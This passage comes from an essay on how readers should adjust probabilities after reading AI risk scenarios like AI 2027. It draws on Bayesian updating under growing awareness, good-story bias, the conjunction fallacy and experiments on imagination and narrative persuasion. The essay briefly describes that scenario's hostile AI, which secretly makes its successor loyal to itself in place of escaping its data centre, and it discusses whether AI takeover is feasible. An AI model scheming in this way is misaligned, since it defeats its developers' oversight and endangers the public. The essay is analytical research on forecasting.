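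A scenario's details can have causes unrelated to belief. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 partly because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Readers who treated the date purely as evidence of belief therefore gave it too much weight.

Novelists have even more reasons of this kind. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls a discussion in which someone inferred from a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much smarter. The character, Tunç Blumenthal, came from the most advanced period of any traveller in the book but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities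 of a fictional character. The only real evidence was that Vinge had chosen to write Blumenthal that way, for reasons that might or might not include a forecast.

Readers can also count the same evidence more than once. Three scenarios, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would take a reader from 10% to 47% if their authors had reached their views independently. If all the authors relied on the same reports and the same few conversations, the second and third scenarios add almost nothing, and the reader should stop near 18%. For the same reason, someone who already knows what an author believes should hardly move when the author turns that belief into a story. Readers also share dramatic scenarios more than dull ones, so a scenario's fame partly reflects their taste for drama.

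### Paths the reader had not considered

In the calculations so far, the reader had already thought of the possibility in question. Conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for learning, requires this. A person who learns A sets their new credence in B to their old credence in B given A, which they can't do if they had never thought of A.

A scenario may show its readers something they had never thought of. In *AI 2027*, for example, the makers of a hostile model rely on it to help design its successor, and it plans to make the successor loyal to itself. It therefore has no need to escape from its data centre, which many people imagine a hostile AI would have to do first. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that when they wrote out the whole scenario, they too noticed connections they had missed, and found some possibilities more or less likely than they had thought.

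*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for such discoveries and gives several historical examples. Columbus could weigh the chances of sinking, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have included the discovery of a new continent among his possible outcomes. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever, but the doctors had not conceived that it could spread disease.

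Under their rule, a person who discovers a new possibility gives it some probability and takes that probability from the old possibilities in proportion. The ratios among the old ones stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

When a scenario introduces a possibility that a reader had never considered, one rule for updating is to keep the ratios between their old credences the same. Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance to AI going reasonably well and 10% to a disaster in which people misuse it, and has never considered a disaster in which an AI pursues aims of its own. A scenario persuades them to give this new possibility 5%. Under the rule, the old credences shrink to 85.5% and 9.5%, still in a ratio of 9 to 1, and the total for disaster rises from 10% to 14.5%. The rule doesn't determine the 5%, so the reader needs some other basis for it.

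Another reader of the same scenario might not change their probabilities at all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways awareness can grow, using the example of someone guessing which film a cinema will show. The person expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If they realize the film might be a drama, their awareness grows by expansion, because their list of genres was incomplete. If they realize the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, their awareness grows by refinement, because each old possibility splits into finer ones.

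The story about the successor doesn't change the total for a reader who already gave a 10% chance to "an AI disaster of some kind". They might now divide that 10% into 3% for disasters like the one in the story and 7% for all the others. Other readers may have reserved some probability for disasters they hadn't thought of. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential, includes entries for "something unforeseen". A reader who had reserved 10% for such disasters can take the new path's 5% out of it, so their total for disaster doesn't change either.

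Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require following this rule, so it may not settle the matter. When people become aware of something new, they may also come to understand the old possibilities differently, and it is then unclear which credences the discovery affects. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), which treats the problem with formal logic, gives a related reason to doubt the rule. A person who can reflect on their own ignorance may think the existence of the new idea is informative about the world, in which case their other beliefs should change too.

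Suppose a reader puts only 10% on "a disaster of some kind" because they tried to think of a way for AI to take control and couldn't. A scenario then shows them a way that they can't fault. They would be right to raise their total, because they have lost their reason for the low number, and if they overlooked one route they have probably overlooked others. This is an exception to the rule that describing one specific form of an event should leave the event's total probability unchanged.

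A scenario can also lower the probability a reader assigns to disaster. The reader might have assumed that experts knew of a convincing route to disaster and hadn't explained it. If the experts' most careful scenario depends on several people behaving stupidly in the same month, the reader learns that the best available route is less plausible than they had supposed.

Schipper (2025) describes how one new idea could cause a much larger jump. In this model, a person is unsure which of several sets of credences to trust, and uses the one they trust most. If they are even slightly unsure of their favourite, becoming aware of a new event may lead them to switch to another. For example, a reader might be torn between treating AI as an ordinary technology, with a 1% chance of disaster, and treating it as a new kind of agent, with a 20% chance. They trust the first view slightly more, so they say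 1%. If a scenario leads them to trust the second view more, they say something close to 20%. This would look like an absurd overreaction to a story, although the reader's trust in the two views may have shifted only a little.

How far readers should move their probabilities therefore depends on how the new path relates to what they already believed. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from counterexamples that the philosopher Anna Mahtani raised against Karni and Vierø's rule. He separates growing awareness into two stages, in which people first revise the set of possibilities they recognize and only then extend their credences to it. In the first stage, a scenario's readers would ask whether the story added a new kind of disaster, divided one they already recognized, or removed a reason for thinking disaster unlikely. Readers who skip this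 stage and ask only how plausible the story felt can easily count a risk twice.

### Good stories and bare possibilities

A story can also make a path seem more probable than it is. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, supposes that people judge which futures are realistic largely from films, television and novels. People would then overrate futures that make good stories, which he calls good-story bias. Hardly any films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and with nothing to take its place, because nobody would enjoy watching them. People may therefore dismiss such an ending as far-fetched, even if it is much more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots.

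Bostrom argues for correcting this bias by moving probability from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones, rather than by lowering one's credence in every frightening scenario. Some boring hypotheses are disasters, so the correction could raise the total probability of existential catastrophe. A reader of *AI 2027* might therefore be more suspicious of the whistleblower, the tense committee meetings and the theft by Chinese spies, which would all suit a thriller, than of the duller general claim that companies may hand over important work to systems they can't check. Harms expects a duller version of the whistleblower's leak, in which serious people decide that the newspaper is exaggerating and return to other news.

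Yudkowsky thinks correcting for particular biases is not enough, because stories can't express probability distributions. In his parody, the hero boards an alien spacecraft with a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% probability of carrying a crowbar, and a 45% probability of carrying a mysterious black disc from Stonehenge. Characters may be ignorant, but the author has to decide what they are carrying. Readers then give all these decisions one short name, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and debate them as if they were one simple idea.

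He argues that by that point they have skipped most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. He compares asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, to picking out a proposition that needs 100 bits of evidence without having the first 98. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 98 bits would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely candidates to four, and choosing among those would take only two more. A reader who asks how likely a story is has let its author narrow the possibilities, and the author may have chosen the story to entertain.

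This argument is strong against taking forecasts from films, but weaker against scenarios whose writers used evidence to narrow the possibilities. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They also published probability distributions alongside the story. The argument still applies to anyone who reads only the story, as most people presumably do. It also explains why Yudkowsky's own later book with Soares argues outside its takeover story that AI would cause extinction, and says the story does not predict the path.

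The philosopher Gregor Betz takes the stricter view that scenarios support only claims about what is possible. If he is right, a scenario should matter almost only to people who think the outcome is impossible. A reader who gives AI takeover a 10% chance already agrees that it is possible, so it seems that a story showing it to be possible should leave their estimate at 10%.

A reader who gives AI takeover a 10% chance may doubt that it is possible. Suppose they think there is only a 20% chance that takeover is feasible, given how factories, armies and power grids work, and a 50% chance that it would happen if it were feasible, which together give 10%. A careful scenario, combined with what they know about factories and armies, persuades them that the chance that it is feasible is 40%. The scenario gives no evidence about how often a feasible takeover would happen, so the second number stays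 at 50% and their credence in takeover doubles to 20%. Another reader could reach the same 10% by being certain that takeover is feasible and thinking that people would prevent it nine times out of ten. That reader already accepts what the scenario demonstrates, so their credence should stay at 10%.

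## Experiments on imagining a future and on looking back from one

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether picturing an event makes people think it more likely, even though picturing it gives them no new evidence. They usually ask students to imagine an election result, an arrest or an illness and then estimate its chances. Most of the events were ordinary, and none of the experiments concerned AI. But the experiments separate features that AI scenarios combine: an outcome to picture, a lot of detail and sometimes, as in the Citrini memo, a narrator who looks back from a later date.

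### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would earn a place in a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. But the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's record for the season, which is surprising because a good season consists mostly of a good record.

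Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined result had come about. Their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it. Carroll took this as support for the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If Carroll was right, a scenario could raise readers' estimates just by giving them a clear picture of the outcome, even if its account of the causes is poor.

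Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the exercise was hypothetical. Hirt and Markman (1995) describe in *Multiple Explanation* an experiment by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do whatever they had explained, although they too knew that the event was made up.

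Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies like these and suggested a reason for the effect. To explain or imagine a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile they neglect the alternatives, so they become more confident that the possibility is true. Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect.

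An author who writes "this is a scenario, not a prediction" asks readers to suppose something without believing it. That is a reasonable request, but if Koehler is right, supposing it is enough to raise their confidence in it.

Imagining can also change what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) summarizes experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them. However, the exercise may have changed what homeowners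 wanted more than what they expected, and they could get cable by signing up. Readers of a story about mass unemployment can't choose whether it happens.

Hirt and Markman call the effect of explaining an outcome robust. They cite demonstrations with elections, sports results, theories about society and people's expectations of their own performance on word puzzles. In one experiment, the added confidence was still there a week later. Most of these studies tried the idea on new material rather than repeating an earlier procedure exactly, so they are better evidence that the effect occurs in many settings than of how large it is. The effect can also fail when people have strong preferences. In a later football experiment, writing about a team winning its next game changed the expectations of neutral spectators, but fans went on expecting what they hoped for.

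### Imagining the same thing repeatedly

People who read an alarming scenario, argue about it and then listen to a podcast on it have imagined the same events several times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of repeated imagining on 30 students, using much smaller events. Each student listed people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random, so a student might have to imagine meeting a particular friend at a baseball stadium in an encounter that involved a cell phone. Each student imagined 90 such encounters, a third pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral.

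The next day the students imagined half of the encounters three more times. They then imagined all 90 once more and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 if students had imagined them once that day and 2.77 if four times. For pleasant encounters the averages were 2.47 and 2.81. For neutral ones they were 2.66 and 2.79, a difference that could easily be chance.

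The emotional encounters at first seemed less plausible than the neutral ones. With repetition they caught up but did not overtake them. One could argue that the students were correcting an initial reluctance to believe in emotional events, but nothing in the experiment shows which ratings were closer to the truth. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal, and the correlation was highest for arousal, at 0.59. Detail increased even though Szpunar and Schacter had told the students not to add any.

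The effect reverses when people imagine changes to their own past. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) asked people to imagine, once or repeatedly, how events in their lives could have gone differently. Repetition made these alternatives easier to imagine and more detailed, but less plausible. So ease and detail can't fully explain how repetition affects plausibility. Perhaps each repetition also reminds people of what actually happened. Readers can't yet compare a scenario about 2030 with what actually happened, so AI scenarios are probably more like the imagined future encounters.

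### When the outcome is hard to imagine

If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, asking them to imagine something difficult should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this with an invented disease. They told students that it was becoming more common on campus and gave each of them one of two lists of symptoms. One list contained familiar complaints, such as low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. The other contained symptoms that are hard to imagine having: a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also imagined three weeks of having the disease.

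Sherman and colleagues found that students who imagined having a disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about the symptoms. When the symptoms were obscure, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. How easily someone can picture a symptom is unrelated to how fast the disease is spreading.

The same could happen with warnings about AI. Readers who can't picture a route to an AI takeover may put its probability too low, and a scenario that supplies one can correct that. But it can also push their estimates too high, because the author's skill has made a takeover easy to picture. A scenario that readers find confusing might lower their estimates. Sherman's experiment doesn't show which of these effects a particular AI story will have, because all the symptoms it used were far simpler than a takeover.

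### Detail and the conjunction error

Adding an event to a story can't make the story more probable, but it can make people think it is. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

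Although the analysts worked on forecasts for a living, those who saw the more detailed crisis gave it over three times the probability that other analysts gave to one part of it alone. The invasion seems to have helped them see why relations might break down. An AI scenario gives readers a reason like this for one event after another.

However, the group that read about Poland may not have made an error. Each analyst saw only one statement, so nobody rated the combined event as more likely than the suspension alone. Reading about Poland may have reminded that group of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked, which would be a good reason for a higher estimate. In that case, the other group made the mistake by giving the suspension too low a probability. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, some of the estimates must be wrong.

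Tversky and Kahneman also ran experiments in which people saw both statements. In the best known, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. About 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Critics reply that participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which is a natural reading when the phrase appears next to "feminist bank teller". This is an implicature of the kind Grice described, and people who draw it are not making a mistake about probability.

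A version with money at stake, which Yudkowsky recounts in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, is harder to explain away. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, so the shorter one is always the better bet. Yet about 65% of the 125 students chose the longer one, apparently because it had more green and looked more like what such a die would produce. Their choice didn't depend on how they understood the word "probability", since they only had to try to win.

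Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer of these errors when they asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. With counts, it is easier to see that, of 100 men, the number who are over 55 and have had a heart attack can't exceed the number who have had a heart attack. Readers of a scenario can likewise imagine 100 ways the next decade might go, then estimate how many include the theft of an AI model and how many of those also include a takeover. Both numbers will still be guesses, but the second can't be larger than the first.

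The forecasters' estimates were all below 1%, so the experiment shows little about how added detail would affect a reader who starts at 10% or 50%. An estimate of 50% cannot triple, for example. The direction of the error is more likely to apply to AI scenarios than its size.

### Naming the possibilities

Details can also change the estimate for a general category, such as "an AI disaster". Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory, someone judging a hypothesis H against an alternative A compares how much support, or evidence, they can think of for each:

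Judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is the amount of support. Naming some of the ways H could happen usually brings more support to mind, although H itself hasn't changed. Suppose a reader can think of 2 units of support for an AI disaster of any kind and 8 units against. Their judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. If someone then lists a cyberattack, an engineered virus and a loss of control over military systems "or any other AI disaster", the support for disaster might rise to 3 units, making the judged probability 3/11, or about 27%. If the list had instead named several ways of avoiding disaster, the judged probability would have fallen.

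In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%, on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Perhaps the second group took the mention of heart disease as a hint that it was important. To check this kind of explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit was arbitrary, so it gave no hint, but the average estimates across digits still added up to more than 100%.

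This error differs from the one the forecasters may have made. If a list of possible disasters covers every case in the general category, the two should have the same probability, because only one of the listed disasters has to happen. A story should be less probable than the category it belongs to, because all of its events have to happen. A reader of one long AI scenario could make both errors, overestimating the probability of the story because its events seem to lead into one another, and then overestimating the probability of AI disasters in general because they have an example in mind.

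Support theory implies that the probabilities people give to two exhaustive alternatives add up to one. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, observed sums above and below one, and extended the theory to allow for this. Naming a possibility often raises the probability people give it, but a writer can't assume that it always will.

Philip Tetlock found a similar problem among specialists. His book on political forecasting by experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), describes scenario exercises in which experts considered several possible futures for a country, including the break-up of Canada. After they had worked through detailed routes to each future, their probabilities added up to more than one, even though only one of the futures could happen. They had found good reasons to raise the probability of each future but had not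 lowered the others to match. The exercise affected flexible thinkers, whom Tetlock calls foxes, more than those who relied on one big idea, even though the foxes were generally the better forecasters. The foxes may have been better at seeing how each future could come about.

By contrast, Hirt and Markman found that considering more than one outcome can improve people's judgments. In three experiments, they asked people to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two. Those who explained only one afterwards overestimated its likelihood. Explaining a second outcome largely corrected this, apparently because it led people to think of further alternatives. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it had to be plausible.

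These results are compatible. People in Hirt and Markman's experiments treated the second explanation as a rival to the first, whereas Tetlock's experts gave each future its own probability without making the probabilities add up to one. Readers comparing several AI scenarios, such as the UK government's five or the OECD's four, can treat them as rivals by dividing 100 points among them and "something else". A second ending, like the hopeful one in *AI 2027*, should also make readers less sure of the first, but only if they find it believable. Harms, who considered only the first ending realistic, presumably benefited little from the second.

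### Past tense and certainty

Retrospective framing means describing a future event as if looking back on it. Changing "unemployment may reach 10% in 2028" to "by 2028 unemployment had reached 10%" moves the event into the past and also presents it as certain. If readers react differently to the two sentences, either change could be responsible.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to think they could have seen it coming. It depends on knowing the real outcome, so it should not affect readers of a scenario set in 2028, who know only what the author made up.

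In *The Effect of Temporal Setting on Likelihood Estimates* (1976), Baruch Fischhoff asked participants to judge how likely various outcomes were. Some read about events set in the past and others about events set in the future. The setting made little consistent difference to their estimates, which suggests that a writer can't make an outcome seem much more probable just by using the past tense.

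In their 1989 paper *Back to the Future*, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington then studied how tense and certainty affect the way people explain events. They varied the two independently, so people explained past or future events that were either certain or only possible. People gave longer explanations when the event was certain, with more reasons, including more concrete incidents. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered little. Asking why an event will definitely happen should therefore prompt about as many reasons as asking why it has happened.

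Writers on management and self-help often describe this result differently. The Handbook Co., a publisher of career guides, says the 1989 paper showed that imagining an event as already past improved people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by ~30%". It also cites a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article by the psychologist Gary Klein, who gave the same figure and helped popularize it.

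Mitchell and colleagues did not measure that ability. The events were hypothetical, so they had no true causes to check people's reasons against. The researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave, but more reasons are not necessarily better ones. Someone who lists 13 causes for an imaginary failure instead of 10 has listed 30% more, but they could all be wrong. The claim is also mistaken about what produced the effect, which was certainty rather than looking back. It would be more accurate to say that people think of more reasons for an event when they assume it is certain.

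### The premortem

Klein's article was about the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Some AI scenarios resemble a premortem, except that readers receive the author's reasons instead of coming up with their own.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the exercise in 2010, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 students a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and assigned them to five groups. One group did a premortem, others criticized the plan in more usual ways, and one did not criticize it. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan most. Whether that made the students' judgments more accurate depends on how good the plan was.

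*Problems with Premortems* (2021), a research poster, reports a series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence but also increased people's tendency to blame outside causes. Participants who imagined their own failure attributed it more to things like the weather or bad luck than to their skill or effort. An AI company that ran a premortem on its safety plans might list many things that competitors and governments had done wrong. It would then be less confident, with some reason, but not much closer to knowing what it should change.

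Neither study supports the 30% figure, because both measured confidence and the kinds of causes people named. To find out whether premortems improve foresight, researchers would have to collect people's reasons before real projects began and compare them with what later went wrong.

### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, ran a large trial of messages about climate change that look back from 2050. The participants were American parents with a child aged 15 or under. All of them read two versions of 2050, one in which most of the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which most had rejected it. The control group read each version as a list of facts. A second group read AI-written letters from an unnamed person living in 2050. A third group gave details of their own child, and the AI model wrote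 the letters as if they came from that child as an adult.

The letters covered much the same developments as the lists but added personal experience. In the good future, the writer hikes through what used to be a dustbowl and sees butterflies. In the bad one, smog covers the city and the local park has turned to dust. In the child's version, bad air forces a wedding indoors.

The letters did not change support for the policies. On a scale from 1 to 7, support averaged 5.78 in the control group, 5.78 among readers of the stranger's letters and 5.73 among readers of the child's. Support was already high, so it had little room to rise. Participants could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. In the control group 46% did so, compared with 50% and 51% in the letter groups. These differences could be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence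 interval for the child's letters runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10.

The letters did make readers feel more empathy for people living in 2050. Empathy rose from 5.28 to 5.90 with the stranger's letters and 5.81 with the child's, again out of 7. But the letters also made the good future seem less likely, with an average rating of 4.70 in the control group, 4.29 with the stranger's letters and 4.40 with the child's. That drop is fairly small, roughly a fifth of the normal spread between people's answers. The bad future seemed slightly more likely to readers of the letters, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned the analysis of the two futures in advance and call it exploratory.

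The letters lowered the rating for the good future, so imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. The disease experiment suggests that readers may have found part of the good letter hard to picture. In that letter, governments around the world finally came together at the end of 2030, and military budgets shrank to pay for forests. The list mentions the smaller budgets and the stable temperatures but not the agreement between governments, which may have been much harder to picture than solar panels. If so, the letter lowered readers' estimate by describing how the good future came about. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that seeing two contrasting futures in one message makes the better one seem less achievable. But their control group also saw both futures, so the contrast alone can't explain the difference.

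The results come from a selected group. Powdthavee and colleagues recruited 3,000 people and had 2,422 left after checks for attention and data quality. As planned in advance, they then excluded about a third of these for not reading both scenarios. This left 1,654 people, with 659 in the control group, 515 who read the stranger's letters and 480 who read the child's. If the 2,422 were divided evenly at the start, about 82% of the control group stayed in the analysis, compared with 64% of the stranger's-letter group and 59% of the child's-letter group.

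Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable if more people drop out of one than another. Parents who read two long letters to the end may be more patient, or more worried about the climate, than those who skimmed two lists. Powdthavee and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and politics, and their main results hardly changed, but they could not adjust for patience. The results also provide little evidence about the people who gave up, and many readers of a long AI scenario will give up too.

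All three groups read messages from the future. The control group read a list titled "Status Report from 2050", and the other two groups read personal letters, so the trial also didn't test the effect of the past tense. It is unclear whether the letters were more vivid than the list, because the letter groups scored no higher than the control group when participants rated how vividly they could picture people's lives in 2050.

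### What tense adds

Tense may affect how people judge an action more than how likely they think it is. Burns, Caruso and Bartels found that people see an act as more intentional when it is in the future than when the same act is in the past. In one experiment, 472 people imagined a game in which another player chose one of three dice. One die mostly favoured the other player, one was fair, and one favoured the participant. Some participants imagined that the game had already happened and others that it was still to come, and the outcome was either good or bad for them.

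*Temporal Perspective and Attributions* adds that people explain a success or failure differently depending on whether they imagine it in the past, the present or the future. Participants imagined themselves or somebody else succeeding or failing, and the timing mainly affected how lasting they thought the causes were. If these findings extend to AI scenarios, an AI company's reckless decision may seem less deliberate to readers when the story is told in retrospect than when it is told in the future tense. They would then blame the company less, without thinking the disaster any more or less likely.

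Looking back may also help the writer. Some psychologists have suggested that people imagine future events in a more typical form than past ones, because real history is full of odd details. A writer posing as a historian might therefore include more of the accidents that Lifland thought *AI 2027* was missing. That would be a reason to write in the past tense, but it wouldn't justify finding the scenario more probable.

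The past tense alone seems to add very little to the probability readers assign to a scenario. Fischhoff found no consistent effect on estimates, and in the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues, people gave extra reasons because the event was presented as certain. An author who worries that a retrospective scenario will persuade people too easily would therefore gain little by rewriting it in the future tense, since "In 2028 unemployment will reach 10%" still presents the event as settled. It would probably help more to stop at important steps and describe a believable way things could have gone differently.

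## Experiments comparing stories with plain analysis

An author who expects AI to disrupt the economy could publish a short report with estimates and reasons instead of a story set in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues published both a story and a set of forecasts. If a story and a report contain the same evidence but the story changes readers' minds more, the difference comes from the form.

A proper test would change only the form and keep the content fixed, which is hard to do. A story about one patient includes details that a table of survival rates leaves out, while the table covers thousands of other patients. The trial of letters from 2050 came closer than most because its lists and letters described much the same developments. In most other experiments, the two messages also differ in content.

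### How a story might persuade

Narrative transportation is a reader's absorption in a story. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, often the one Green and Brock published in 2000. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) gives the usual explanation of why absorption should make a story more persuasive. People who notice an attempt to persuade them tend to resist by thinking of counterarguments. An absorbed reader may not notice the attempt, or may not want to spoil the story by arguing with it. Sympathy for the characters could also reduce resistance by making readers more trusting.

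When China steals an American AI model in *AI 2027*, readers probably want to know what happens next. They may be less likely to stop and ask how the theft would happen than if they had read in a report that China will probably steal a model.

Stories could also persuade in other ways. They give readers something to picture, which can make an event seem more likely. They can make a distant problem feel close by showing how it would affect one person. Readers may also remember them for longer. The difference matters because a memorable story could have no special effect on the day people read it but a large one a week later. A story that makes a risk feel close could make people care more about it without thinking it more likely.

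The evidence for transportation, or absorption in a story, is weaker than its fame suggests. Oschatz and Marker combined the studies in their sample that had measured it. Stories absorbed people more than other messages did, and people who were more absorbed were slightly more persuaded. But the estimated effect of stories through transportation was only 0.01, compared with 0.13 for the rest of their effect. In follow-up measurements, the effect through transportation was too small to distinguish from zero. Only a handful of studies measured absorption, so the estimate could be far off, but if it is roughly right, most of the advantage of stories has some other cause.

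### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis by Oschatz and Marker combined the results of 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and measured the effects both immediately and later. Right after exposure, the stories were slightly more persuasive, by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who got the story was more persuaded than about 56% of those who got the other message, where 50% would mean no difference.

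Stories had an advantage of 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs, the outcome closest to a probability estimate. The 95% confidence interval for beliefs runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so stories might still have a small advantage or disadvantage there.

At follow-up, two months later on average, stories had an overall advantage of 0.16, and Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists. They also found that it was smaller in studies with longer delays, by 0.002 for each extra day, a slope they describe as close to zero. Over 60 days, however, that adds up to 0.12, which is most of the advantage. A safer conclusion is that stories keep their advantage for some weeks, and that little is known about whether it lasts six months. All but two of the studies were about health.

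*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) compared stories specifically with statistics. It found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The suggested reason is that beliefs and attitudes depend mostly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. The result for attitudes contradicts Oschatz and Marker, possibly because a brochure full of general advice is less persuasive than good statistics. Neither analysis found that stories were better at changing beliefs.

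Whether stories or statistics have more influence also depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the issue involved a severe threat, their health or themselves. Statistics had more influence when engagement was low. In environmental communication, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised risk perception and the intention to act, and that video strengthened their effect on risk perception. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, such as when they were about the reader's own area.

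The medium mattered in health research too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combines 25 studies with 9,330 participants. Audio and video stories had a significant effect on persuasion, but printed ones did not. The overall correlation between getting a story and being persuaded was 0.063, which Oschatz and Marker convert to 0.13 standard deviations, almost the same as their own figure.

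These conditions have mixed implications for AI scenarios. A story about human extinction involves a severe threat, so by Freling and colleagues' criterion it should persuade more than a table of forecasts. But most AI scenarios are long written texts, and health stories did worst in print. Choi and colleagues' result on risk perception seems the most relevant, but people can perceive a risk as greater because it seems more probable, more harmful or just more frightening.

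Outside the laboratory, stories don't seem to have a large advantage in argument. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and award a mark to any comment that changes it. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses of the forum in which including a story did not correlate strongly with success. This evidence is weak because commenters choose when to tell a story. If they do so mainly when they have no better argument, stories will look less persuasive than they are.

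### What remains after a day

The best evidence on how long the effects of stories and plain analysis last comes from Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann's *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022). They asked people to estimate a probability, which few of the studies above did, and asked again the next day.

Graeber and colleagues asked participants to estimate, for each of three hypothetical products, the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Participants were told that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible starting estimate was 50%. For one product, they then got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a story, which was a single review with its rating and six or seven sentences about the customer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale fish, sushi rolls that fall apart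 and a rude waiter. For the third product, they got no further information.

Accurate answers improved people's chances of a $30 prize. If the randomly chosen review was positive, the chance of winning, in percent, was

100 − (estimate − 100)² / 100

and if it was negative, the 100 inside the brackets became 0. Someone who answered 70% therefore had a 91% chance of winning if the review was positive and a 51% chance if it was negative. Under this rule, people do best on average by stating what they actually believe. Only a tenth of participants were eligible for a prize, but nobody knew in advance who they would be.

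The final sample was 985 people, who knew the information would matter again the next day. Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted writing it down.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
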